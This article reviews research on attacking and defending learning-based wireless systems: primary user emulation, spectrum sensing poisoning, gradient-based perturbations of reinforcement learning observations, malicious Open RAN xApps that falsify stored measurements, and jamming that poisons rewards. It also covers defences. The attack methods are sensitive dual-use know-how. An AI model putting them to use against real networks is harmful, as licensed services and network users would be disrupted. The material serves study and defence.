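Secondary users must give way to the primary user, and *primary user emulation* exploits this rule. The attacker imitates the primary user's signal while secondary users are sensing the channel, so they leave a free channel unused. The attacker can then stop transmitting, because a secondary user that finds the channel occupied stays silent for the rest of the slot.

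An attacker that emulates a primary user gets no feedback from the channel it attacks. It hears nothing whether it drove a user away or nobody wanted the channel, while a jammer can listen for acknowledgements to find out whether it disrupted a transmission. *Online Learning with Randomized Feedback Graphs for Optimal PUE Attacks* (Dabaghchian, Alipour-Fanid and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how well an attacker can learn without feedback from the attacked channel.

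In the model, the attacker picks one of K channels in each slot. It scores 1 if the secondary user was trying to use that channel and 0 otherwise, but never sees the score. It has no prior knowledge of the primary users' activity or the secondary user's access rule. Its regret after T slots is the total score it would have earned by always attacking the best single channel, minus its actual total score.

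If slots are too short for the attacker to change channels within one, it has to choose between attacking and observing. The algorithm for this case observes in slot t with probability

δ_t = min{ 1, (K ln K / t)^(1/3) }

and picks the channel to observe at random. Finding the secondary user there raises the channel's weight, and the attacker chooses its targets with probabilities proportional to the weights. With ten channels, it spends about 28% of its time observing around slot 1,000 and 6% around slot 100,000. If it cut back faster, it could settle on the wrong channel, and if it cut back more slowly, it would waste slots in which it could have attacked. Its regret grows in the order of T^(2/3).

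An attacker that can switch channels quickly does much better. It attacks one channel during the sensing phase, then observes another, chosen at random, during the transmission phase of the same slot. Its regret grows only on the order of √T. Dabaghchian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on either order, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their formulas show how much this one observation helps. Over 100,000 slots on ten channels, an attacker that must choose between attacking and observing lands at most about 18,200 fewer hits than it would by always attacking the best single channel. For an attacker that can do both, the limit is about 3,500. Watching m channels instead of one divides the limit by √m, though it still grows with the square root of the number of slots, so the first few extra channels help most. In a simulation with 40 channels, watching ten was close to the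 best possible.

The simulated victim in Dabaghchian and colleagues' experiments used Hedge, a rule that shifts probability towards channels with a good record, rather than deep reinforcement learning. It saw the result on every channel in every slot, but the attack still greatly reduced its traffic.

An attacker can have low regret and still do little damage, because regret here compares it only with staying on the best single channel, which works poorly against a radio that keeps moving. If a radio rotates evenly through 16 channels, an attacker that stays on one hits it in one slot out of 16 and still has no regret. To do more harm, the emulator would have to predict the next channel from recent ones, as the learning jammers do.

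### Interfering while the radio senses

An attacker can mislead a radio without imitating another user if the radio relies on a neural network to interpret what it senses. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) studies a transmitter whose network predicts from sensing results which slots will be idle. The adversary trains its own network to predict when the transmitter will succeed, then transmits during the short sensing period so that the transmitter works from false data.

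Attacking the sensing period takes far less energy than jamming the data. If sensing takes one millisecond of a ten-millisecond slot and data takes the other nine, the attacker needs a ninth of the energy at the same power. These short bursts are also harder to detect. The attacker can use them to mislead the transmitter's individual decisions or to corrupt the data it later retrains on.

The attack in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, a paper from earlier in the same year, reduced throughput almost entirely by keeping the transmitter from trying to transmit. Throughput fell from 98.96% to 3.13%, but the share of attempted transmissions that succeeded fell only from 96.94% to 75%. Dividing throughput by success rate shows that the number of attempts must have fallen by about 96%.

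The defence in Sagduyu and colleagues' 2019 paper misleads the attacker in the same way. The transmitter deliberately makes a few wrong decisions, choosing the slots by its network's confidence, so that the attacker trains on misleading examples. This helped the transmitter keep up its throughput, and it did not need to know whether an attacker was present. Randomised channel choices protect a radio from a learning jammer similarly, since both defences give up some good slots to make the attacker's predictions less accurate.

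The victim in both papers is a supervised model that predicts idle slots. It learns from labelled examples and does not plan for later rewards. A reinforcement learning agent that takes sensing results as its input would receive the same false data. The 16-channel radio of 2020 would not, because it transmits without sensing first and learns about a channel only from the outcome. *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, also targets deep-learning spectrum sensing, combining conventional interference with data poisoning.

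### False reports from fellow users

A single radio can miss a primary user if a building blocks the signal. In *cooperative sensing*, several radios therefore send their results to a fusion centre, which combines them into one decision. A learning agent may receive that decision as its observation, and a malicious radio in the group can make it wrong by reporting false results, without transmitting any interference.

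A selfish user might report a free channel as occupied to keep it for itself. Unlike a distant transmitter, it could also make an occupied channel seem free by falsely reporting it as free, which would lead the others to interfere with the primary user.

How much damage one dishonest radio can do depends on how the centre combines the reports. In a constructed example, nine radios sense a free channel, and each honest radio wrongly reports it as occupied 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the centre treats the channel as occupied whenever any radio says so, it is wrong about 9% of the time when all the radios are honest, and every time when one radio always reports "occupied". Under a majority rule, one such radio causes an error less than once in a million slots. Four cause an error in about 5% of slots, because they need only one honest radio to err, and five control the result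 completely. However, the majority rule misses a primary user that only a few of the radios can detect.

If the centre averages measured signal strengths instead of counting votes, a single false report can shift the average by any amount if its value is large enough. If the centre limits reports to plausible values, a false report can shift the average by only a ninth of the largest change the limit allows. However, a small change in each input may be enough to mislead a neural network.

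### How a small change can flip an action

Suppose an agent scores each channel by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. It has 256 inputs, like the 16-channel radio, and channel A leads channel B by 0.3. At every input, the weights for A and B differ by 0.02, in favour of A at some inputs and B at others. An attacker who moves every input by ε in whichever direction favours B changes the comparison by

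256 × 0.02 × ε = 5.12 ε

The agent switches to B once ε exceeds 0.3 / 5.12, or about 0.059. An attacker who could change only one input would have to move it by 15 to get the same result. Random noise is far less effective than a chosen perturbation because most of its effects cancel out. If the directions are random, the typical shift is only 0.02 × √256 × ε, or 0.32ε, so ε would have to be about 0.94 for a typical shift of 0.3.

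A jammer could not carry out this attack on the real 16-channel radio, because it can only change a +1 in the radio's record to a −1. In the linear example, each such change shifts the comparison by at most 0.04, so the jammer would have to spoil eight of the last 16 slots, all of them slots where the weights favour A.

Neural networks are not linear, but over a small enough range they behave almost as if they were. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) relies on this. Let L(o) be a loss that rises as the network moves away from its original answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacking and Defensing Modulation Recognition with Deep Learning*, set out the derivation for networks that identify a signal's modulation. For a small perturbation δ,

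L(o + δ) ≈ L(o) + ∇L(o) · δ

If no input may change by more than ε, the right-hand side is largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

δ = ε sign(∇L(o))

For a classifier, L measures the error against the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so the attacker uses the action a* that the agent would take on the true observation:

L(o) = −log π(a* | o)

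Raising this loss makes a* less likely. A deep Q-network outputs values instead of probabilities, but the attacker can convert them to probabilities by setting π(a | o) proportional to e^Q(o, a). *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, the 2017 paper on Atari games, applied the method to reinforcement learning policies this way.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and calculates the gradient afresh after each one:

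oₙ₊₁ = clip( oₙ + α sign(∇L(oₙ)) )

Here α is the step size, and the clip function keeps each input within ε of its original value. Some versions start from a random point within that range. Unlike FGSM, PGD can follow the network's curvature, but it takes longer to compute.

Both methods need the network's weights or a surrogate network. *Malicious Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access*, published in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2025, compares a white-box attack on agents that choose channels with a black-box jamming attack. In simulation, both attacks disrupted the agents' access to the spectrum and reduced the performance of the whole system, and the proposed defences made the agents more robust. An attacker who knows the weights can work out which input values to aim for, but must still get them into the agent's input, and a perturbation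 sent by radio may not arrive intact.

### Choosing the moment and the message

An attacker with a limited budget needs to know when a wrong action would hurt a reinforcement learning agent, because changing the agent's action does not always do so. For example, a radio that moves from one good channel to another loses nothing.

Attackers usually decide when to strike by comparing the agent's own Q values. In the Atari experiment by Lin and colleagues, the attacker struck when the gap between the best and worst actions was large. Another rule uses the gap between the best action and the runner-up. Suppose three channels have Q values of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5. The gap between best and worst is 2.5, which suggests a good moment to attack, but the gap between the top two is only 0.1. The attack is worthwhile only if it can push the radio onto the third channel, since moving it to the second would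 do almost no harm.

Standen and colleagues extended this idea in 2026 to agents that send one another messages, a setting close to cooperative sensing. Their attacker knows every agent's network. In each attacked step, it alters some of the messages that one agent receives. To find the weakest link, it calculates how sensitive its loss function is to each message:

P(i, j) = Σ | ∂L / ∂m_ij |

where m_ij is the message from agent j to agent i, and the sum runs over the numbers in that message. The attacker alters the messages with the highest P, targets the agent for which those messages have the highest total, and strikes only when the total exceeds a threshold. It then uses PGD to calculate the changes.

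One experiment used a simulated road network with four junctions and up to 20 agents, each of which could only stop or go. When the agents shared their observations, they had 0.14 collisions per episode without an attack and 18.03 when about half of the steps were attacked. A simpler attack, timed by the ratio of the highest to the lowest Q value, also changed the victim's action almost every time but caused only 0.16 collisions per episode. The two attacks would therefore seem equally successful if they were judged only by how often they changed the victim's action.

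The choice of loss function made a similar difference. Standen and colleagues compared the ordinary loss, which makes the agent's preferred action less likely, with one that makes its worst action more likely. The agents' reward was −28.2 without an attack, −31.7 under the ordinary loss and −218.4 under the second loss. The gap between the two losses seems odd because, with only two actions, both push the agent towards the same alternative.

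A likely explanation, which the paper does not give, is that the two losses lead the attacker to strike at different moments. If p is the probability of the preferred action, the gradient of the ordinary loss is proportional to 1 − p and that of the other loss to p. The attacker strikes when the gradient is large, so with the ordinary loss it tends to strike when the agent is undecided and switching actions does little harm. With the other loss, it strikes when the agent is sure, for example because another vehicle is in the way.

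Some attacks helped the agents. In a navigation game, altering messages in a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents had not learned to play as well as the method assumes, so a forced change sometimes replaced a poor action with a better one.

Agents that had learned their own short code resisted the attacks much better. On the same road network, no attack raised their collisions above 0.67 per episode, compared with 0.16 without an attack. The limit on the attacker may explain part of this. Each message was a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, so two different messages were at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by a distance of only 1, so it could distort a message but never turn it into another valid one. The experiment does not test a dishonest member of the group, who could simply send the wrong message.

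### A program that edits the measurements

An Open RAN controller can give an attacker the exact control over inputs that FGSM and PGD assume. Base stations send measurements such as signal quality, throughput and error rates to the near-real-time controller, which stores them in a database. xApps read the measurements through a *shared data layer* and send decisions back to the network. A malicious xApp that can write to this database can change the measurements before another xApp reads them.

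*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) explains why an xApp might have this access. The security group of the O-RAN Alliance, which develops the architecture's specifications, has noted that the databases lack authentication or authorisation. A malicious xApp could also get past a weak approval process, as malicious phone apps have done in established app stores. Using such an xApp would cost an attacker much less than running a jammer or a fake base station. A supplier could instead hide a trigger in a ready-made control policy, a danger that *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) links to the growing market in pretrained xApps.

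Dayaratne and colleagues use the example of traffic steering, the assignment of phones to cells. One xApp records measurements in a database, another uses them to predict the throughput a phone would get from its current and neighbouring cells, and a third decides whether to move the phone. If an attacker altered the database to make a congested cell look fast, the third xApp could send even more phones to it. Dayaratne and colleagues analyse possible attacks but do not run an experiment.

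Two experiments altered the data in such a controller, but the target in both was a classifier that identifies interference, not a reinforcement learning agent. In both, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

| Experiment | Classifier's input | Largest change per input (ε) | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapavath and colleagues, 2023 | Images of simulated 5G signals | 0.04 | 99.9% | 0% |
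| Chiejina and colleagues, 2024 | Images of recorded signals | 0.1 | 98% | 0% |
| Chiejina and colleagues, 2024 | Network measurements | 0.1 | 97.9% | 3.7% |

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, ran their classifier in a laboratory controller connected to a simulated network. The classifier sorted signals into three classes, and a fixed rule set the base station's response to each. The base station switched to a more robust modulation for interference that swept across frequencies, changed channel for interference on one steady frequency, and did nothing for a clean signal. The PGD attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and FGSM at higher strengths reduced it to the level of random guessing. These errors triggered the wrong countermeasures, so the network lost capacity and dropped more bits.

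Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, tested the same idea with real radio transmissions. Their xApp checked for a jammer. If it found none, the base station used the highest possible data rate; otherwise, the base station adapted the rate to the conditions. A malicious xApp altered the data so that jammed signals looked clean. The base station then kept sending too fast for the conditions, which lowered throughput and increased errors.

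FGSM hurt this network slightly more than PGD did, although PGD is in principle the stronger method. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to speed, because the malicious xApp had to change the newest data before the classifier read it, and FGSM takes one step while PGD took five. They also found the image-based version easier to mislead than the measurement-based one. Each image has 16,384 pixels, while the other version has 60 inputs (four measurements over 15 time windows), and many small changes can have a larger combined effect than a few, as in the linear example.

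Training the classifiers differently restored their accuracy under attack to 96% and 98.3%, but the researchers left several other well-known attacks for later work.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) cites both experiments when discussing threats to Open RAN applications that use reinforcement learning, but they support that concern only indirectly. In both networks, a fixed rule turned each classification into an action, so a wrong classification led directly to a wrong action. A reinforcement learning xApp may have several actions that are almost equally good, which would reduce the effect of a false input. It might also recover when the next measurements show the result of a bad choice. But an attacker who can edit the database could falsify those measurements too. If the agent calculates its reward from them, the attacker could make a bad action look successful, and the agent would learn to repeat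 it.

The same kind of access threatens other programs in the controller. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), a malicious xApp replaces letters in stored control messages with near-identical characters from other alphabets to mislead a program that looks for abnormal behaviour. That program is also a conventional machine learning model.

A false measurement affects the network for longer when the controller makes decisions less often. An xApp on the near-real-time controller makes a new decision every 10 milliseconds to one second. According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), the attacker has to alter the data within that window and keep doing so, because fresh data soon replaces it. Open RAN also has a slower controller that sets longer-term policies, typically at intervals of several minutes to hours. A false input there can affect the network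 for much longer, and small changes can build up, so the attacker need not act as quickly and can be harder to notice.

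## Can an agent be made to tolerate false observations?

A radio or controller cannot always keep false data out, so some defences train the agent to act sensibly on observations that may be wrong. Others clean or reject suspicious data, or check where it came from. Most of the training and cleaning methods were developed on video games and simulated robots, and few have been tested on wireless networks.

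### Acting on an altered state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem a mathematical form, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one element to an ordinary Markov decision process: a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The attacker picks a state ν(s) from this set. The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from s:

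a drawn from π(· | ν(s)),  s′ drawn from p(· | s, a)

A false observation therefore does harm only through the action it causes. This model does not cover jammers, because they change the true state of a channel. It also does not cover attackers whose choices depend on earlier slots, a case that Zhang and colleagues leave for later work.

For a fixed policy, the damage from the worst possible attack is the solution of

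V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′. Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose that one of two channels is good in each slot, and the attacker can make either one look good. A radio that trusts its observation always fails, while one that ignores it and tosses a coin succeeds half the time. A radio that always uses channel 1 does better than the coin when channel 1 is good and worse when channel 2 is. No policy achieves the best possible result in both cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in general: a random policy may offer protection that no deterministic policy matches in every state, and a policy that is best in all states may not exist.

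### Keeping the action stable

They therefore aim for a policy whose actions change little when its observations do. Let D be the largest difference that an allowed perturbation can make to the probability of any set of actions. The attacker can then lower the agent's expected discounted reward by at most

2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] R_max D

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and +1, this comes to 182 D. The discounted total can only range from −10 to +10, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.11. It is mainly a reason to keep D small, and too loose to predict how a real agent will perform.

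A deep Q-network always takes its top-rated action, so a perturbation either changes the action completely or has no effect. Its training adds a penalty, called a *regulariser*, for each state s:

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the top action on the true state and c is a small safety margin. In the earlier linear example, channel A led channel B by 0.3, and a perturbation of size ε could reduce that lead by up to 5.12ε. At ε = 0.05, the worst perturbation leaves a lead of 0.044. If c is 0.1, training keeps adjusting the weights until the lead under the worst perturbation is at least 0.1.

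Training can use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the worst perturbation, but the search may miss it. Training can also use *convex relaxation*, which replaces the network with a simpler outer limit on its possible outputs. This method may overestimate the danger but never underestimates it. If the top action keeps its lead even under this limit, the result is a *certificate* that no perturbation within the bound can change that action.

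A certificate does not show that the action was a good one, and it does not cover larger perturbations. An action without a certificate may still withstand an attack. In the Atari game Pong, an agent trained with the PGD version kept a perfect score under attack even though none of its actions had a certificate.

Certificates of this kind suit the 16-channel radio poorly. One jammed slot changes an entry in the radio's record by 2, so a certificate for changes of up to 0.1 would not cover it. A certificate for changes of up to 2 in every entry would cover all possible records, so it would hold only if the radio chose the same channel whatever it had observed. A certificate that limits the number of altered entries would suit this radio better.

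### Training under attack

*Adversarial training* is more direct: it exposes the agent to perturbed observations while it learns. Early versions were simple, such as one by Kos and colleagues that, as Wu and colleagues describe it, mixed perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with random noise. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of training with their regulariser. The adversarially trained agents in the table faced perturbations in half of their training steps. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack and then under attack.

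| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (Atari) | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway (Atari) | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 |
| Humanoid (simulated robot) | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Adversarial training gave no protection against attacks, and it lowered the reward when there was no attack. The Humanoid agent hardly learned to move. Unlike a classifier, which is given the correct label during training even when its input is perturbed, an agent has to learn from the consequences of its own actions. If the attack makes it fail from the start, it rarely reaches situations where it could earn a reward.

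The competing method's designers reported these figures, but Behzadan and Munir had also found it hard for agents to adapt during training. Their adversarial training raised the Pong score under attack only from −21 to −5.

The choice of attack also matters in testing, because a defence that has faced only a weak attack may look stronger than it is. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, an ordinary agent scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under one that relied on the agent's own critic, so it seemed almost immune. Zhang and colleagues then had the attacker learn its own estimate of the agent's action values, and the score fell to 914.

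According to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), adversarial training is enough against known attacks but not against new or more general ones, as Gleave and colleagues had found with their retrained robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) addresses this by training an attacker alongside the agent, holding one fixed while the other learns. The agent therefore keeps facing attacks aimed at its current policy. This method takes much more computation and doesn't scale to image inputs, though scaling would be less of a problem for a radio with a few dozen or a few hundred inputs.

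### Choosing the strength of the attack

An agent learns little from weak attacks during training, but strong ones can make its task impossible. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single strength is right for every situation. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover from almost any false observation, but one that loses track of its position on a narrow bridge falls off, however long it trains. If the agent has to cross the bridge, the attack there must be mild.

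Their method limits the attack by the reward that it leaves within reach. For a state s and action a, the attack must satisfy

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

where each Q is the reward that a policy adapted to those conditions could still earn. Q_clean assumes no attack and Q_worst the most damaging attack allowed. Suppose a radio could earn 8 without an attack and 2 under the worst one. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 within reach. The same rule permits a strong perturbation when many channels are clean and only a slight one when a single channel is usable.

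In practice nobody knows these values, so a neural network learns to estimate the reward each strength would lead to. At every step the algorithm considers 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it, so that the agent also faces some very hard cases.

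Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 30 million steps of additional training. Agents trained at one constant attack strength resisted attacks of that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths protected agents against a wider range of attacks. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 beat both at every attack strength tested and also earned a higher reward without an attack. The evidence is thin because it comes from one robot and three training runs per setting. The reward estimates also come from an older copy of the agent's policy, so the limit on the attack is approximate.

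### Cleaning and rejecting observations

An operator who has bought a finished policy may be unable to retrain it, but can still filter its inputs. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for a simulated car that observes 25 numbers. One adds a little random noise to disrupt the perturbation. Another is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean observations. The third uses *principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions in which clean data varies most and discards the rest. The car acts on the average of the three results.

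| | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Best figure for any single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The average did far better than any single filter. Mohan and colleagues hypothesize that each filter makes up for the failures of the others. The autoencoder's narrowest layer has 64 neurons, more than the 25 inputs, so it doesn't have to discard the perturbation. This may be one reason it helped so little alone.

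The attack was also easy to defend against, because it calculated its perturbations against the unfiltered policy, as if the attacker did not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker could include the filters in the calculation and look for a perturbation that survives them. In Open RAN, *ORAN-DEFEND* applies a related kind of filtering to hidden triggers.

A detector rejects suspicious observations instead of repairing them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes detectors that use a separately trained model or examine how the policy's loss curves around an observation. The agent then skips the flagged observation, which works only if new ones keep arriving and it doesn't have to act on every one. A radio can skip a slot by staying silent, but an attacker who wants it silent could then trigger the detector instead of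 fooling the policy. *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (2024) applies detection to spectrum data and, as its title indicates, uses an input's distance from the point where the classifier would change its answer. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works will tend to leave the input close to that point.

### Changes in meaning

All these methods are designed for small numerical changes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that changes what an image shows. It uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Recent history guides the model, so the false image fits what came before. At each step, the attack also steers the image towards making the agent choose a harmful action, while an autoencoder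 keeps the image realistic.

The attack has two versions. One alters a detail of the real scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other creates an imaginary sequence in which the car seems to have already passed the crossing.

One of the strongest defences tested combines a diffusion model that cleans the images with a deliberately cautious policy. In Freeway, where an undisturbed agent scored 34.1, a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels altered only 3.2% of the defended agent's actions and reduced its score to 29.0. Altering details reduced the score to 21.8. The imaginary sequence altered 51.4% of the agent's actions and reduced its score to 10.6. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues' regulariser had kept a perfect score when pixels could change by one level, but it gave the worst possible score of −21 against both altered details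 and the imaginary sequence.

Sun and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that their attack breaks all known defences and cuts rewards by more than half. When they altered details in only a quarter of the steps, another diffusion-based defence still scored 31.0 in Freeway, although the imaginary sequence cut its score to 14.6. The attacker also knows the policy, the defences and the true state at every moment, and a single true observation can expose the imaginary sequence.

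An attacker could also replace network measurements with false values that are within the normal range. A malicious xApp could make a busy cell look quiet this way, and the errors could be far larger than any ε used in training. A separate measurement of the same cell would help more here than a more stable policy.

### Defences tested on wireless controllers

The experiments so far in this section used games, simulated robots or driving simulators, and none of the wireless studies discussed here has repeated them. The closest wireless test is in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024), which attacks an xApp trained with deep Q-learning to decide which cell each phone should use. The xApp treats the network as a graph of cells and phones, scores the graph that each possible connection would produce, and picks the connection with the highest score. Without an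 attack, it improved coverage by 54% on average, measured by the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of phones exceed.

The attacker can alter data inside the xApp, on the links that carry measurements to it, or over the air by disturbing the signals that phones measure. Moving a phone to its second-best cell would do little harm, so the attacker tries to crowd as many phones as possible onto a few cells. The attack reduced coverage by as much as 50%, which would more than cancel the average gain, since 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77.

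Balakrishnan and colleagues then changed the xApp's training to prepare it for over-the-air attacks. Coverage under attack was 15% better than without the defence, over a range of perturbation sizes. This is direct evidence that robust training can help a reinforcement learning controller, but the gain is modest compared with those reported for games.

Chiejina and colleagues tested *distillation* on their interference classifiers, which are not reinforcement learning agents. They first train a "teacher" network whose output probabilities are

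P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and T is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 10. A "student" network of the same size then learns mainly to copy these softer probabilities, which should make its answers change less abruptly. It runs as fast as the original network because it is no larger.

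Distillation restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Adversarial training helped the measurement-based classifier somewhat and the image-based one very little. The comparison is biased towards distillation, though, because the adversarial training used perturbations of size 0.02 while the attacks went up to 0.1. Chiejina and colleagues also did not test the Carlini–Wagner attack, which its inventors showed in 2017 could defeat distilled image classifiers.

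### Checking where the data came from

A radio that detects an apparent primary user can check whether the signal is genuine. If the primary user is a television transmitter, its position is public, so comparing signal strength at different sensors gives a rough check. If two sensors are 10 and 10.5 kilometres from the tower, their readings in open space should differ by about 0.4 decibels. An impostor 100 metres from one sensor and 400 metres from the other would produce a difference of 12 decibels. Buildings can also cause large differences, so a network needs several sensors to be confident. The method is much weaker for primary users that move, such as wireless microphones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues' 2013 paper on primary user emulation proposed combining location checks with energy detection, supported by a database.

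Another way to identify a transmitter is by its hardware, because small manufacturing differences leave traces in the signal that a receiver can learn to recognise. But if a neural network does the recognising, an attacker may be able to mislead it with perturbations as well. A radio can also compare the signal's timing with the primary user's usual activity. This would expose a careless impostor but not one that copies the pattern, and it could reject a genuine user whose habits have changed. A radio that accepts an impostor loses a free slot, while one that rejects a real primary user interferes with a licensed service. The second error is worse, so a radio should give up the slot when the checks are inconclusive, although this leaves attackers some opportunity to deceive it.

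An agent can cross-check its sensors without knowing who sent the signal. If nine sensors measure the same channel and at most four are dishonest, the median lies within the range of the honest readings, whereas the average can fall outside it. The attacker can still push the median towards the highest or lowest honest reading, and the method fails if the sensors share a weakness that lets one attack alter most of them.

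None of this helps if a program alters the measurements after they reach the controller. For Open RAN, Dayaratne and colleagues propose letting each xApp read and write only the data its task requires, and making it prove its identity each time it requests access. A monitoring program would learn how legitimate xApps use the database and raise an alarm at unusual behaviour. Operators could also examine an xApp's code before installing it, and use secure hardware to record changes to the data. Dayaratne and colleagues report no experiments on these measures and leave open how to enforce them without slowing the controller down.

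The full control loop in Chiejina and colleagues' system took 546 milliseconds with images and 56 milliseconds with network measurements, against an upper limit of one second. This suggests that about 450 and 940 milliseconds, respectively, are left for security checks, though a controller that must act every 10 milliseconds would have almost no time for them.

Access rules also cannot stop a program from misusing access it needs. If an attacker controls the xApp that records measurements for other xApps, every false entry comes from an authorised source. So do the false readings that phones report after an attacker disturbs the signals they measure.

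## Why can a short attack do damage after it ends?

A short attack can do lasting damage if the agent is still learning. Each jammed transmission can lower the agent's estimate of a good action's value, so the agent may keep avoiding that action after the jamming stops. This is a form of *reward poisoning*, which means corrupting the rewards from which an agent learns. An agent that has stopped learning goes back to normal once its channels and observations are clean again.

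### Seven jammed slots

In a hypothetical example, a radio has ten actions and considers only immediate rewards. The best action is worth 1, the second-best is worth 0.5, and the radio's estimates are correct when the attack begins. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt moves the estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the reward just received. A jammed attempt earns 0, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.9. After six jammed attempts, the estimate for the best action is 0.531, which is still the highest. The seventh lowers it to 0.478, and the radio switches to the second-best action.

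From then on, the radio tries the better action only when it explores. With 5% exploration spread over ten actions, it retries that action with probability 0.005 per slot, or once in 200 slots on average. One success then raises the estimate to 0.478 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.478) = 0.530, and the radio returns to its old choice. The radio loses 7 units of reward during the seven jammed slots and about 100 more over the next 200 slots, because it earns 0.5 per slot instead of 1.

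A jammer can prolong the damage with little extra jamming by also blocking the first retry. The estimate then falls to 0.430, and the radio needs two successes to recover, which takes about 400 more slots.

With a deep Q-network, recovery could be slower or faster than in the example. The network trains repeatedly on stored experience, so false failures keep affecting it until newer records replace them. It also uses the same weights for every situation, so a false failure in one situation can lower estimates in others, and a success elsewhere can help raise them again.

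### Jamming a base station's resource blocks

Network slicing divides a mobile network's capacity among services with different needs, such as video and sensor reports. A base station divides its frequency band into small shares called *resource blocks* and assigns them to incoming requests. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of jamming on a base station that learns how to assign these blocks.

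The base station in the experiment has 11 blocks. Thirty users together send an average of 1.5 requests per 0.23-millisecond slot. Each request has a priority weight from 1 to 5, a required data rate, a deadline, and a lifetime of one to ten slots during which it occupies its blocks. The base station receives a reward equal to the weight of each request it serves. It uses Q-learning with a table rather than a neural network, so the experiment does not directly show how a deep agent would respond.

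The attacker senses which blocks are free and jams some of them, up to a limit set by its energy budget. If it jams a block that the base station assigns to a request, the request fails and earns no reward, and the user's device sends a failure message. The attacker can recognize this message by its short length and timing, without decoding it. It trains its own Q-table as a surrogate for the base station's, using the number of failed requests as its reward. With 11 free blocks and a budget of five, it chooses among 463 actions, including doing nothing. It cannot see the requests' weights, so it values a request of weight 1 as highly as one of weight 5.

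Shi and colleagues compared this attacker with a random jammer and a myopic one, which tries to cause as many failures as possible in the current slot. Each attack lasted 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds. They then measured how long the average reward took to return to 3.032 per slot, its level without an attack. Each cell gives the recovery time in slots, followed by the total reward lost during recovery.

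| Blocks jammed, of 11 | Learned attack | Myopic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,038 / 736 | 1,035 / 670 | 1,197 / 507 |
| 2 | 1,191 / 912 | 1,060 / 788 | 1,233 / 751 |
| 3 | 1,548 / 1,006 | 1,028 / 837 | 1,170 / 908 |
| 4 | 2,086 / 1,039 | 1,207 / 895 | 1,180 / 1,032 |
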